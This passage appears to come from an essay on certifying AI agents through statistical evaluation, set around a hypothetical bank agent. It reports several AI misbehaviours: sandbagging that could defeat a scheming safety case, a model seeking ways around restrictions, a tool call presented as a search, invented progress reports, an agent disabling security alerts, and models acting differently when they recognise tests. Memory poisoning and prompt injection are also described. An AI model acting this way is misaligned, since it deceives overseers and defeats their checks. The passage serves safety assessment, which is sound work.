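The bank can still multiply if its factor for the second test is the probability that an unsafe agent passes it after passing the first. With the blind spot included, each evaluation alone misses an unsafe agent 14.5% of the time, so the first clean result cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of about seven. An unsafe agent that has passed once has a 41% chance of passing again, so the second clean result cuts the odds by a factor of 2.4.

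Two evaluations that share no tools can also tend to miss the same unsafe agents, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of unsafe agents have obvious faults and half have subtle ones, and each evaluation misses 1% of the first group and 19% of the second, with independent misses within each group. Each evaluation misses 10% of unsafe agents overall, but 1.8% get past both, nearly twice the 1% expected if the misses were independent overall.

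Asking the same AI grader for several verdicts doesn't correct the mistakes it makes consistently. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats such verdicts as correlated and discounts them with a design effect. A grader from another company may make the same mistakes. In one family of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed the same variant, although the models rarely failed the other three.

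Kaur describes a more general limit. If a model infers that it is being tested and uses the same strategy for every test, all the results depend on that strategy. Together they cannot provide more information about the model's safety than the strategy does.

To measure how much its evaluations overlap, the bank could plant different faults in copies of its agent and count how many get past both. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such faults get past both, the bank would need to plant about 300 and have none do so.

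### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers often try to avoid shared weaknesses by supporting a claim with two different kinds of evidence, called the legs of the argument. A British defence standard, for example, suggested a logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model to find out how much confidence the second leg adds.

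One safety argument combines testing with a proof to support the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The testing depends on an oracle, which decides whether a test result counts as a failure. The proof shows that the program matches its specification, so it depends on the specification being right. Doubts about the oracle and the specification are likely to be correlated, because someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both wrong. To be cautious, the model of this argument assumes that testers with a wrong oracle never see a failure and that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds.

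In one plausible example, Littlewood and Wright found that a successful proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found that a fully successful second leg can also lower confidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that the specification for the bank's payment checker is wrong, perhaps because it mishandles joint accounts. The checker has a 95% chance of meeting its limit if the specification is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. The tests catch 95% of checkers that exceed the limit, but none if the testers score against a wrong specification. When the specification is right, the proof succeeds only if the checker has no faults.

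| How testers score the tests | Chance of no faults if the specification is right | Doubt after clean tests | Doubt after clean tests and a successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a separate record of approvals | 90% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Against the same specification | 90% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Against the same specification | 10% | 2.9% | 17% |

When the tests and the proof rely on the same specification, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether that specification is correct, and the proof cannot reduce that doubt. In the bottom row, the engineers expect a few small faults and so expect the proof to fail. When it succeeds instead, the chance that the specification is wrong rises from 5% to 34%, which also makes the test results weaker evidence. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

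*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds a similar effect within a single long test. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but has some doubt about whether the test outcomes are independent. As the system passes more tests without failing, the assessor's confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses rises and then falls. A very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the oracle misses failures.

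If the system might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling as passing evaluations accumulate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the bank's agent is fault-free, and who thinks there is a 5% chance that failures cluster, could never be more than about 94.7% confident that the agent meets its limit. This is a worst-case figure from conservative Bayesian inference, and evidence that removed the doubt about independence would also remove the ceiling. An assessor can be more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Real failures are still undesirable for the bank, but it can plant some to check that its grader notices them.

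### Twenty certificates at once

Suppose the bank lists 20 hazards, tests for each at a 5% error level, and issues a separate certificate for each test the agent passes. If the agent exceeded all 20 limits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance would be 5% if the errors always occurred together, and could reach 100% if no two errors ever occurred together.

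The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, raises the same difficulty for beliefs. An author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the statements and the admission cannot all be true. The conflict is less puzzling if belief comes in degrees. Someone who is 95% sure of each of 20 independent statements should be only 36% sure that all of them are true. The bank's engineers can likewise have good reason to trust each certificate and still expect at least one to be wrong.

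The usual statistical remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error level by the number of tests, so the bank would use 0.25% for each certificate. The chance of issuing even one false certificate then stays at or below 5%, however the errors are related. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, each certificate would need 5,989 clean sessions instead of 2,995.

The bank doesn't need this correction if it releases the agent only if it passes all 20 tests. An agent that is unsafe in any listed respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it, and therefore at most a 5% chance of release. The 64% matters when people use the certificates separately, such as when one department relies on the privacy certificate and another on the fraud certificate. Requiring all 20 passes rejects more good agents, because an agent with a 95% chance of passing each test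 has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

The permitted rates of harm also add up. An agent that barely met each of 20 limits of 1 in 10 million could cause some kind of harm in 1 in 500,000 sessions. To control the total, the bank could check every test session for all 20 hazards and count the session as a failure if any occurred. Thirty million clean sessions would then bound the combined rate at 1 in 10 million, though only for those 20 hazards.

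### When the rules for combining scores disagree

Evaluations often produce scores as well as passes, and a certifier needs a rule for combining them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that high-risk systems be required to reach a threshold on every dimension, but would allow weighted averages for low-risk administrative uses. A certifier could also judge each system by its lowest score. The three rules can each favour a different agent, as in this invented example, where each score is the percentage of attacks that the agent resisted.

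| | Unauthorised transfers (pass mark 99) | Leaked account details (pass mark 95) | Help for fraudsters (pass mark 80) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 100 | 79 | 93.0 | 79 |
| Agent B | 99 | 95 | 80 | 91.3 | 80 |
| Agent C | 90 | 91 | 90 | 90.3 | 90 |

Agent A has the highest average because its perfect scores make up for its weakness against fraudsters. Agent C has the highest minimum score, although it lets through ten times as many unauthorised transfers as Agent B. Only Agent B reaches every pass mark.

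An average makes sense if the bank can express all the harms in one unit, such as money, because expected losses add up, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit on any one harm. Judging by the lowest score assumes the scales are comparable, but resisting 90% of attacks might be good for fraud advice and terrible for transfers. Separate pass marks avoid both problems, but they treat a system that narrowly misses a mark the same as one that misses it badly.

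A pass mark can also hide how few tests a score is based on. If Agent B's score of 99 for transfers came from 100 attacks, one of which succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 4.7%. Where human safety is at stake, Saparning would require the lower end of the score's confidence interval to reach the threshold. Agent B would then have to face about 470 attacks, with no more than one succeeding.

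Using the lowest score among a system's parts can overstate the robustness of the whole system. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* gives two voting models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 a combined score of 0.6, whereas an equally weighted average would give 0.7. But suppose the models worked in sequence, so that an attacker needed to fool only one of them. If they resisted 80% and 60% of attacks, the pair would resist 48% if their failures were independent and only 40% if they never failed on the same attack.

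### How a safety case arranges mixed evidence

A safety case can include a mathematical proof, a red-team campaign and an inspection of the bank's records, which no scoring rule can easily combine, because it explains what each piece of evidence is for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. The evidence can include test results, experiments, formal proofs, expert judgement, comparisons with other systems, studies of a model's internal mechanisms and data from real use.

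The bank's main claim is that the agent makes at most one unauthorised transfer in 10 million sessions. It could support this with two smaller claims: that the agent attempts such a transfer in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions, and that the payment checker lets through at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. Test sessions would support the claim about the agent, and a proof and separate tests would support the claim about the checker. To multiply the two rates, the bank must also show that the checker's rate holds for the kinds of transfer the agent actually attempts.

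*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives different rules for calculating confidence depending on how the supporting claims are related. Doubt here means the probability that a claim is false.

| How the supporting claims are related | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent support for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% leave 0.5% |
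| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average the confidence, weighted by share of risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| All must hold, and may be correlated | Add the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% leave up to 15% |

The rule for combining results can affect overall confidence more than the evidence does. If the bank were 95% confident about each of its 20 hazards, an equally weighted average would give 95%, but adding the 5% doubts would give a total doubt of 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence would be zero. The average is suitable for estimating how likely the agent is to cope with whichever hazard arises on a given occasion, and adding the doubts is suitable for judging whether it meets all 20 limits.

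Bloomfield and Rushby previously assumed that a main claim holds only if all its supporting claims do, but found that this always produced very low confidence in the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with part of a safety case about cyber misuse. It conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach in the individual claims and even harder in the whole argument, though several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

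Treating different kinds of evidence as independent needs its own justification. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. The assessor is only 90% sure that they are, so multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. This calculation is too harsh because it treats both results as worthless if they are related. Another of their formulas, meant for overlapping evidence, keeps the stronger result and gives at least 95%.

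### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case that relied almost entirely on behavioural evaluations, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and the evaluations indicated that Gemini did not have both.

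*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) assessed this argument with a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. Six reviewers spent about four person-months, with little input from DeepMind. They judged that 11 evaluations of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests, because most measured the same ability. They based this on what the tests covered and did not measure a correlation, but such overlap weakens the evidence much as correlated results would.

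For both abilities, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviours the evaluations looked for. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They gave no likelihood ratios in their main findings, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

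The case made two arguments, one for the absence of each ability, and either was meant to be enough. But both relied on the same kind of evidence, so a model that deliberately underperformed could have undermined both at once. Barrett and colleagues noted that the case did not rule this out. They also rejected the premise that lacking either ability was enough, arguing that a model with only one of them could still cause severe harm.

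One of the main premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. More evaluations could not have fixed this premise. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, without anyone having to hide anything. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because it falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses.

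The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to find reasons to reject the safety case and held it to the standard of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. They praised the case's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish the evaluations, and attributed the gaps in the case to the state of the field.

They also wanted evidence about the developer, such as how it controls changes to the model, protects its testing systems from interference and maintains human oversight under commercial pressure. The bank would need similar evidence for its payment checker. A proof that the checker is correct is useless if the bank later installs a different version or if staff can switch it off to clear a backlog.

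## Failure modes that no test was written for

The bank's list of 20 hazards contains only the dangers that its staff thought of. A failure mode that nobody has thought to test for isn't necessarily rare. The bank knows about forged instructions, so even if they succeed only once in a million sessions, its testers can write thousands of them and study that failure directly. They can't do this with a failure that nobody has imagined.

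Unknown failures sometimes turn out to be common. Some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this "calculator hacking" was the only new form of misalignment the company identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. In GPT-5.1, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour measured.

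A failure mode that a bank's testers have never thought of may be one that a fraud investigator at another bank has dealt with for years. The testers may therefore learn more by asking outsiders than by running more test sessions.

### Why more passes stop helping

Suppose that before testing, the bank's engineers give an 80% probability to the agent being safe. They give 15% to a fault that causes a failure in 1 in 1,000 test sessions, and 5% to a fault that the tests cannot trigger but real use can. A safe agent gets through every test session cleanly, and so does an agent whose fault the tests cannot trigger. Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities:

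| Clean sessions | Safe | Fault the tests would catch | Fault the tests cannot trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 88.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 3,000 | 93.3% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| 10 million | 94.1% | 0.0% | 5.9% |

Perfect results eliminate the 15%, which leaves

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

Passing the tests slightly raises the probability of the fault they cannot trigger, because it makes the other fault, which they would have exposed, less likely. The odds that the agent is safe rather than carrying this hidden fault stay at 16 to 1, because a clean session is equally probable in both cases.

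Because an unsafe release was 100 times as costly as a delay, the cost rule required the odds of a fault to be no higher than 1 to 100. The odds would never fall below 1 to 16, however many clean sessions the bank ran, so the rule could block a release permanently.

A new evaluation can raise the limit only if it can catch faults that the bank's sessions cannot trigger. If it would catch half of those faults, and the agent passed, the probability that the agent is safe would rise to 97%. To reach 99%, the evaluation would have to catch about 84% of them.

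### Where the 5% could come from

Some faults are triggered only by inputs that a test cannot produce. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low. A testing tool that cannot simulate a low battery will never find it. Other faults do occur during testing, but the checking software doesn't flag them as failures.

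The bank's simulated sessions might each start with an empty memory, while the real agent keeps notes on its customers. A fraudster could plant a false note in one session, and weeks later the agent could treat it as the customer's own instruction. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that stored material can become "silently authoritative" in this way. They also describe attackers who spread a harmful request over many turns that each look harmless. Their perspective paper does not estimate how often such failures happen.

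Interactions between agents may also cause failures that no test was written for. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that some of the company's models exchanged messages across supposedly isolated training environments. Tests that examine one agent at a time cannot reproduce this, although the article doesn't establish whether OpenAI's standard tests had missed it.

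These examples make a hidden fault plausible, but they don't justify setting its probability at 5% rather than 1% or 20%. A track record could help. The agent's vendor would need 18 previous releases, all with clean tests and no serious surprise in use, to bring the chance of a surprise in the next one down to 5% by the formula used earlier for software projects. Those releases would also have to resemble the new one closely enough to count as evidence about it.

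### Estimating what has not yet appeared

The failures testers have seen provide some information about the ones they haven't. Suppose the bank samples 10,000 sessions from real use, and reviewers sort the failures they find by kind. Some kinds appear many times, but four appear only once.

Now imagine that the bank sets one session aside at random and looks at the other 9,999. The missing session contains a kind of failure that the others lack only if that kind appears exactly once in the whole record. Four sessions in 10,000 meet this condition (if no session contains two of the four kinds). The next session the bank samples is in almost the same position as the one it set aside, so

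chance of a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

The Good–Turing estimate for the bank is 4/10,000, or 0.04%, which implies that about 4,000 of the year's 10 million sessions would contain a kind of failure absent from the sample. Even if the engineers fixed every failure they had seen without causing new ones, those 4,000 sessions would still fail, while the certificate allows about one failed session.

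Böhme's *STADS* (2018) notes that, according to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists surveying a forest similarly want to know how many species they have missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely seen species to learn about unseen ones.

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing often finds no failures, and the estimated chance of a failure would then be zero, which is too optimistic. Böhme therefore counts kinds of behaviour, such as the branches of code that an input executes, and treats a failure as a new kind of behaviour. The chance of seeing any new behaviour is then an upper bound on the chance of seeing a failure.

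The bank could sort its sessions by the sequence of tools the agent used. If 50 of 10,000 clean sessions each followed a sequence seen in no other session, the next session would have about a 0.5% chance of following a new one. This is a much looser bound on failures than the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for the same record, so it is more useful as a sign that the agent still behaves in ways its testers haven't seen.

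Testers can also estimate how much they would gain from further testing. Suppose that, besides the four kinds of failure seen once, the bank saw two kinds exactly twice. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of kinds not yet seen as 4²/(2 × 2), or four. Another 10,000 sessions should then lower the chance of a new kind from 0.04% to about 0.015%.

Extending this calculation much further would be unwise, because it treats the missing kinds of failure as equally common and Chao's formula gives only a lower bound on their number. By this calculation, only about 83,000 more sessions would bring the chance down to the certificate's limit of 1 in 10 million. A few much rarer kinds would hardly affect the first 10,000 extra sessions, but they would make up most of the risk that remained after 83,000.

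### When the estimate goes wrong

The sessions must be independent samples from the use that the certificate covers. Sessions that the bank's testers invented could be used to estimate only how often more such sessions would produce something new. Real conversations can also be unrepresentative of the covered use. OpenAI cautions that older public chats may not produce the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current private traffic.

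Red teams break the assumption deliberately, because they use each result to choose the next attack. In software, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer learns from feedback in this way. An engineer who trusted those estimators might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the accepted risk.

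The estimate can also be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th test run enters a rarely visited region containing about 1,000 pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The usual estimator divides this number by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method had a median error one-fifth that of the usual estimator.

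Random error is considerable too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds however common or rare the different kinds are. With 95% probability, an estimate from N trials is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

of the true value. For 10,000 sessions this margin is about 5.1 percentage points, more than a hundred times the estimate of 0.04%. The guarantee is very cautious because it covers every possible case. If the bank treats its four kinds as an ordinary random count, the 95% range is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 sessions a year, which is still far above the limit.

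The bank's reviewers can change the estimate by relabelling the failures, even though the agent stays the same. Suppose the four kinds of failure seen once were obeying instructions hidden in a payment reference, an attachment, a payee's name and a web page. If the reviewers class them all as "obeyed a hidden instruction", they have one kind seen four times, and the estimate falls to zero.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied a similar effect in wearable-sensor data. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 categories. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78, and the share of recordings in categories with few examples rose. With still finer categories, about 95% of expected use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. The datasets were small, and such a figure depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the data. The bank should therefore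 set its categories before reviewing the sessions.

Even a good estimate would not show whether 4,000 failures were clumsy replies or emptied accounts. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each category by the harm it could cause. But to use it for unknown failures, the bank would have to decide how harmful they are before anyone has seen them. Checking whether the failures found so far were mild helps somewhat, but a severe kind may be missing from the record because it is rare.

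### Searching without a list

Testers can look for failures without first deciding what kind. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that starts from users' reactions. AI judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, which were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. The judges then work out whether the assistant did anything to cause the change in mood, and group the problems they find.

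The judges found an assistant that promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. Another assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows after an ambiguous request. A third ended nearly every message by asking permission to continue. Each of these requests for permission was harmless on its own, so a test that graded single replies would probably have passed them all.

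This search depends on users reacting. Sheahan calls one discovery, a possible gift-card scam, "a fortunate catch" because the judges noticed it only through the distress in the suspected scammer's own messages. A customer of the bank could stay cheerful throughout a session in which the agent sent money to the wrong person. The bank would do better to start from disputed payments and unexplained ledger changes, then read the sessions behind them.

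Automated searches can also create new situations. *ProbeAgent* (2026) proposes a system that explains an agent's observed failures, uses the explanations to build further tasks, and groups the resulting failures by cause. Since it starts from failures that someone has already recognised, it may be better at finding similar failures than entirely different ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The failures appeared after OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to the model, which could work alone for long periods, and OpenAI then paused access. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. Some of its actions also seemed acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody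 would have approved.

In this case, a long history of earlier models stopping at restrictions would have been poor evidence about a model that persisted, because the earlier models never got far enough to reveal the problem. The case is also evidence that a small release under close observation can expose what the evaluations miss. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and it turned the incidents into new tests.

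Calculator hacking is a milder example. OpenAI later found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. Both cases are public because the company chose to describe them, so we can't use them to estimate how often other developers' tests miss something. When an open-ended search finds nothing, we also don't know what share of faults it would catch. Planting faults can measure only part of this, because somebody has to think of them first.

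### Whether unknown failures make certification impossible

The case against certification can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A certificate covers whatever the system does in use, including failures that nobody has imagined.
2. An evaluation gives evidence only about failures that its trials can trigger and its graders can recognise.
3. Good behaviour in tested cases gives no reason to expect good behaviour in untested ones.

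If all three are true, no number of passing evaluations can justify a certificate.

The premise about scope is correct for the bank. Its certificate is a promise that money will rarely leave an account without approval, and customers won't care whether anyone foresaw the cause of an unapproved transfer.

The premise about what evaluations can detect is also correct, but it weakens the case for certification less than it seems to. The bank can detect a failure without recognising its cause, because its ledger records every unapproved payment. If the test sessions were a random sample of future use, 30 million clean ones would put an upper limit of 1 in 10 million on the rate of unauthorised transfers from all causes, known and unknown. The 94% limit arose only because the engineers allowed for a fault that real sessions can trigger and test sessions cannot. The strength of the objection therefore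 depends on how much test sessions differ from real ones.

Böhme recounts a similar argument about untested cases that the computer scientist John Rushby made in the early 1990s. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict the rest because it responds smoothly to changes in load. Software can work perfectly on one input and fail on a nearly identical one, so Rushby saw little justification for extrapolating from test results. Böhme replies that modern estimators don't assume smoothness, because they depend on how often testers meet something new. A sceptic can easily write a program with a fault that random inputs would almost never reach, but Böhme argues that typical programs are not like that.

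That reply works better for accidents than for fraud, because a fraudster searches for inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. Böhme accepts a version of this limit, since the estimate applies only to attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

A certificate can rest on more than evaluations. For example, a working payment checker stops an unapproved transfer no matter why the agent attempted it, and a cap on each transfer limits the loss from failures that nobody predicted.

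People who argue that certification is possible usually point to aviation and medicine. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight because of metal fatigue, although a test section of the fuselage had withstood many more pressure cycles than either aircraft had flown. Earlier tests at higher pressure had made that section unusually resistant to fatigue. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for about five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Authorities still certify airliners and approve drugs, and they rely on accident investigations and side-effect reports to find what the original tests missed.

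Societies accept certificates despite unknown failures, but the evidence behind this common practice may still be weak. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual security researchers decided, mostly from experience.

The comparison also assumes that the product changes slowly. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, and an airliner design can remain in service for decades, with authorities reviewing major modifications. Engineers can therefore apply what they learn from a failure in the third year to aircraft that will still be flying in the twentieth. A new ability in an AI model can bring kinds of failure that no one could have found in earlier versions, as OpenAI's long-running model showed.

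Long records also matter, but even aviation's are not sufficient on their own. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours in 30 years. If none failed catastrophically, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the required rate of one per billion. The rest of the confidence has to come from understanding the design and its predecessors. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, earlier flights had shown unexpected erosion without ending in catastrophe. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the disaster, who warned that surviving a danger engineers did not completely understand was no guarantee of surviving it again.

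A popular AI system can build up a record of millions of conversations in a short time. But some failures may appear only after a new type of fraud or a change in payment rules, and more conversations this month cannot test next year's conditions. Frequent updates also shorten each version's record. If the bank replaced its agent's model every three months, each version would handle about 2.5 million sessions. Even if every session were clean, the bound on a version's failure rate would be 1.2 in a million when the bank retired it, 12 times the certificate's limit.

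## Whether behaviour under test carries over to use

Every bound on the agent's failure rate applies only to sessions like the ones the bank tested. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised transfer in every session that involves a joint account, and none of the test scripts includes one. All 3,000 test sessions would be clean, and the failure rate in use would equal the share of real sessions that involve a joint account. That share might be 1% or 20%, and the bank could not tell which from the test record.

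Kaur makes the general point that a clean test result limits the failure rate on the distribution of inputs used in testing, but not on the distribution met in use, because the failures may all lie among inputs that are very rare in testing and very common in use. Running more trials from the test distribution does not change this. A certifier needs an assumption that links the two distributions to conclude anything about use.

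### Linking the tests to real use

The most convenient assumption is that the test sessions are a random sample of future real ones, in which case the rule of three applies directly. A weaker assumption is that no kind of session is more than k times as common in use as in testing. Then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in testing

If joint accounts come up in 1 in 1,000 test sessions and 1 in 10 real ones, k is at least 100. With k at 100, the bank's 3,000 clean sessions bound the failure rate in use at 10% instead of 0.1%, and meeting the certificate's limit would take 3 billion clean sessions instead of 30 million. If some kinds of session never occur in testing, no value of k is large enough, and the bank has to add those sessions' whole share of use to the bound. If 1% of real sessions were unlike anything in the tests, and k were 1 for the rest, the bound would be about 1.1%.

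Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and the 400-prompt HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Measured by meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two test sets were also about as far from each other as from real use, so doing well on both does not show how a model behaves with ordinary users.

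Some such gap is inevitable, because requests for harmful material resemble one another more than they resemble questions about recipes or homework. The comparison also leaves out messages from attackers, the part of real use that matters most for severe harm. Kaur points out that the real queries came from ordinary users, so a test set could be far from those queries but close to what attackers send. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing test sets.

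Even a small change to an input can make a model behave differently in use than it did under test. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when an attacker puts the same request in the past tense, translates it or encodes it. The bank's agent might likewise obey a forged instruction in Portuguese that it refused in English.

A developer can also check directly whether better evaluation results lead to better behaviour in use. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving its long-running model, trained later versions to do better on them, and found that this made those versions safer in production. It gave no figures, and the finding concerns failures the company had already seen, but a linking assumption needs this kind of evidence.

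### Models that recognise tests

A test session can contain exactly the words a customer would use and still look different to the agent from real use. For example, the account balances may all be round numbers, or the same payee may appear in every session. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its behaviour changes.

Current models easily recognise ordinary evaluations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each of six groups of evaluations as tests. They also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly ones where users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Most of the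 giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file named "solution.py".

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of runs on tests for scheming, but in only about 1% of runs on tests for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. According to cheema, Anthropic found that internal recognition of a test affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that OpenAI has also found that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often.

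In the worst case for the bank, its agent behaves safely whenever it recognises a test. Only the sessions it mistook for real use would then be evidence of how it behaves in use. If it recognised half of the 3,000 sessions as tests, the other 1,500 would put an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate in use. If it recognised 99%, the other 30 would give a bound of about 10%. If it recognised all of them, the clean record would give no bound.

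### Six models that did worse under evaluation

OpenAI's evidence on how recognising a test affects behaviour suggests the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents on long tasks in which they must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models they compared had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in production, using real decisions that depended on a comparable distinction for the production rate.

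The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. That is only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that varied what the agent was told. Telling it that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the success rate. Telling it the evaluation's true objective raised the rate substantially, and telling it a false one lowered it substantially.

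SEIKOURI reports that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when told the test checked whether it respected warnings, but only 18% when told the same test checked whether it resisted prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A likely explanation is that a model on guard against planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it. The bank's agent could make the same mistake with an account note that forbids further payments.

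Misreadings like this also happen outside tests. SEIKOURI describes an OpenAI agent in internal use that was told not to send Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts.

If the bank's agent behaved like these six models, its test record would understate its safety, and a clean result would be stronger evidence than it looked. But the comparison with production is imperfect because evaluation designers usually try to write hard cases, so an agent may do better in production partly because real warnings are easier to interpret. The experiment avoids this problem because it changed only the stated objective. It shows how much an agent's beliefs about a test can matter, but not how much of the gap between test and production behaviour they explain. OpenAI has started to track this gap for its models.

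### When a model behaves better because it is being tested

A small experiment on an Anthropic model found the opposite effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the added line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, the previous model, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

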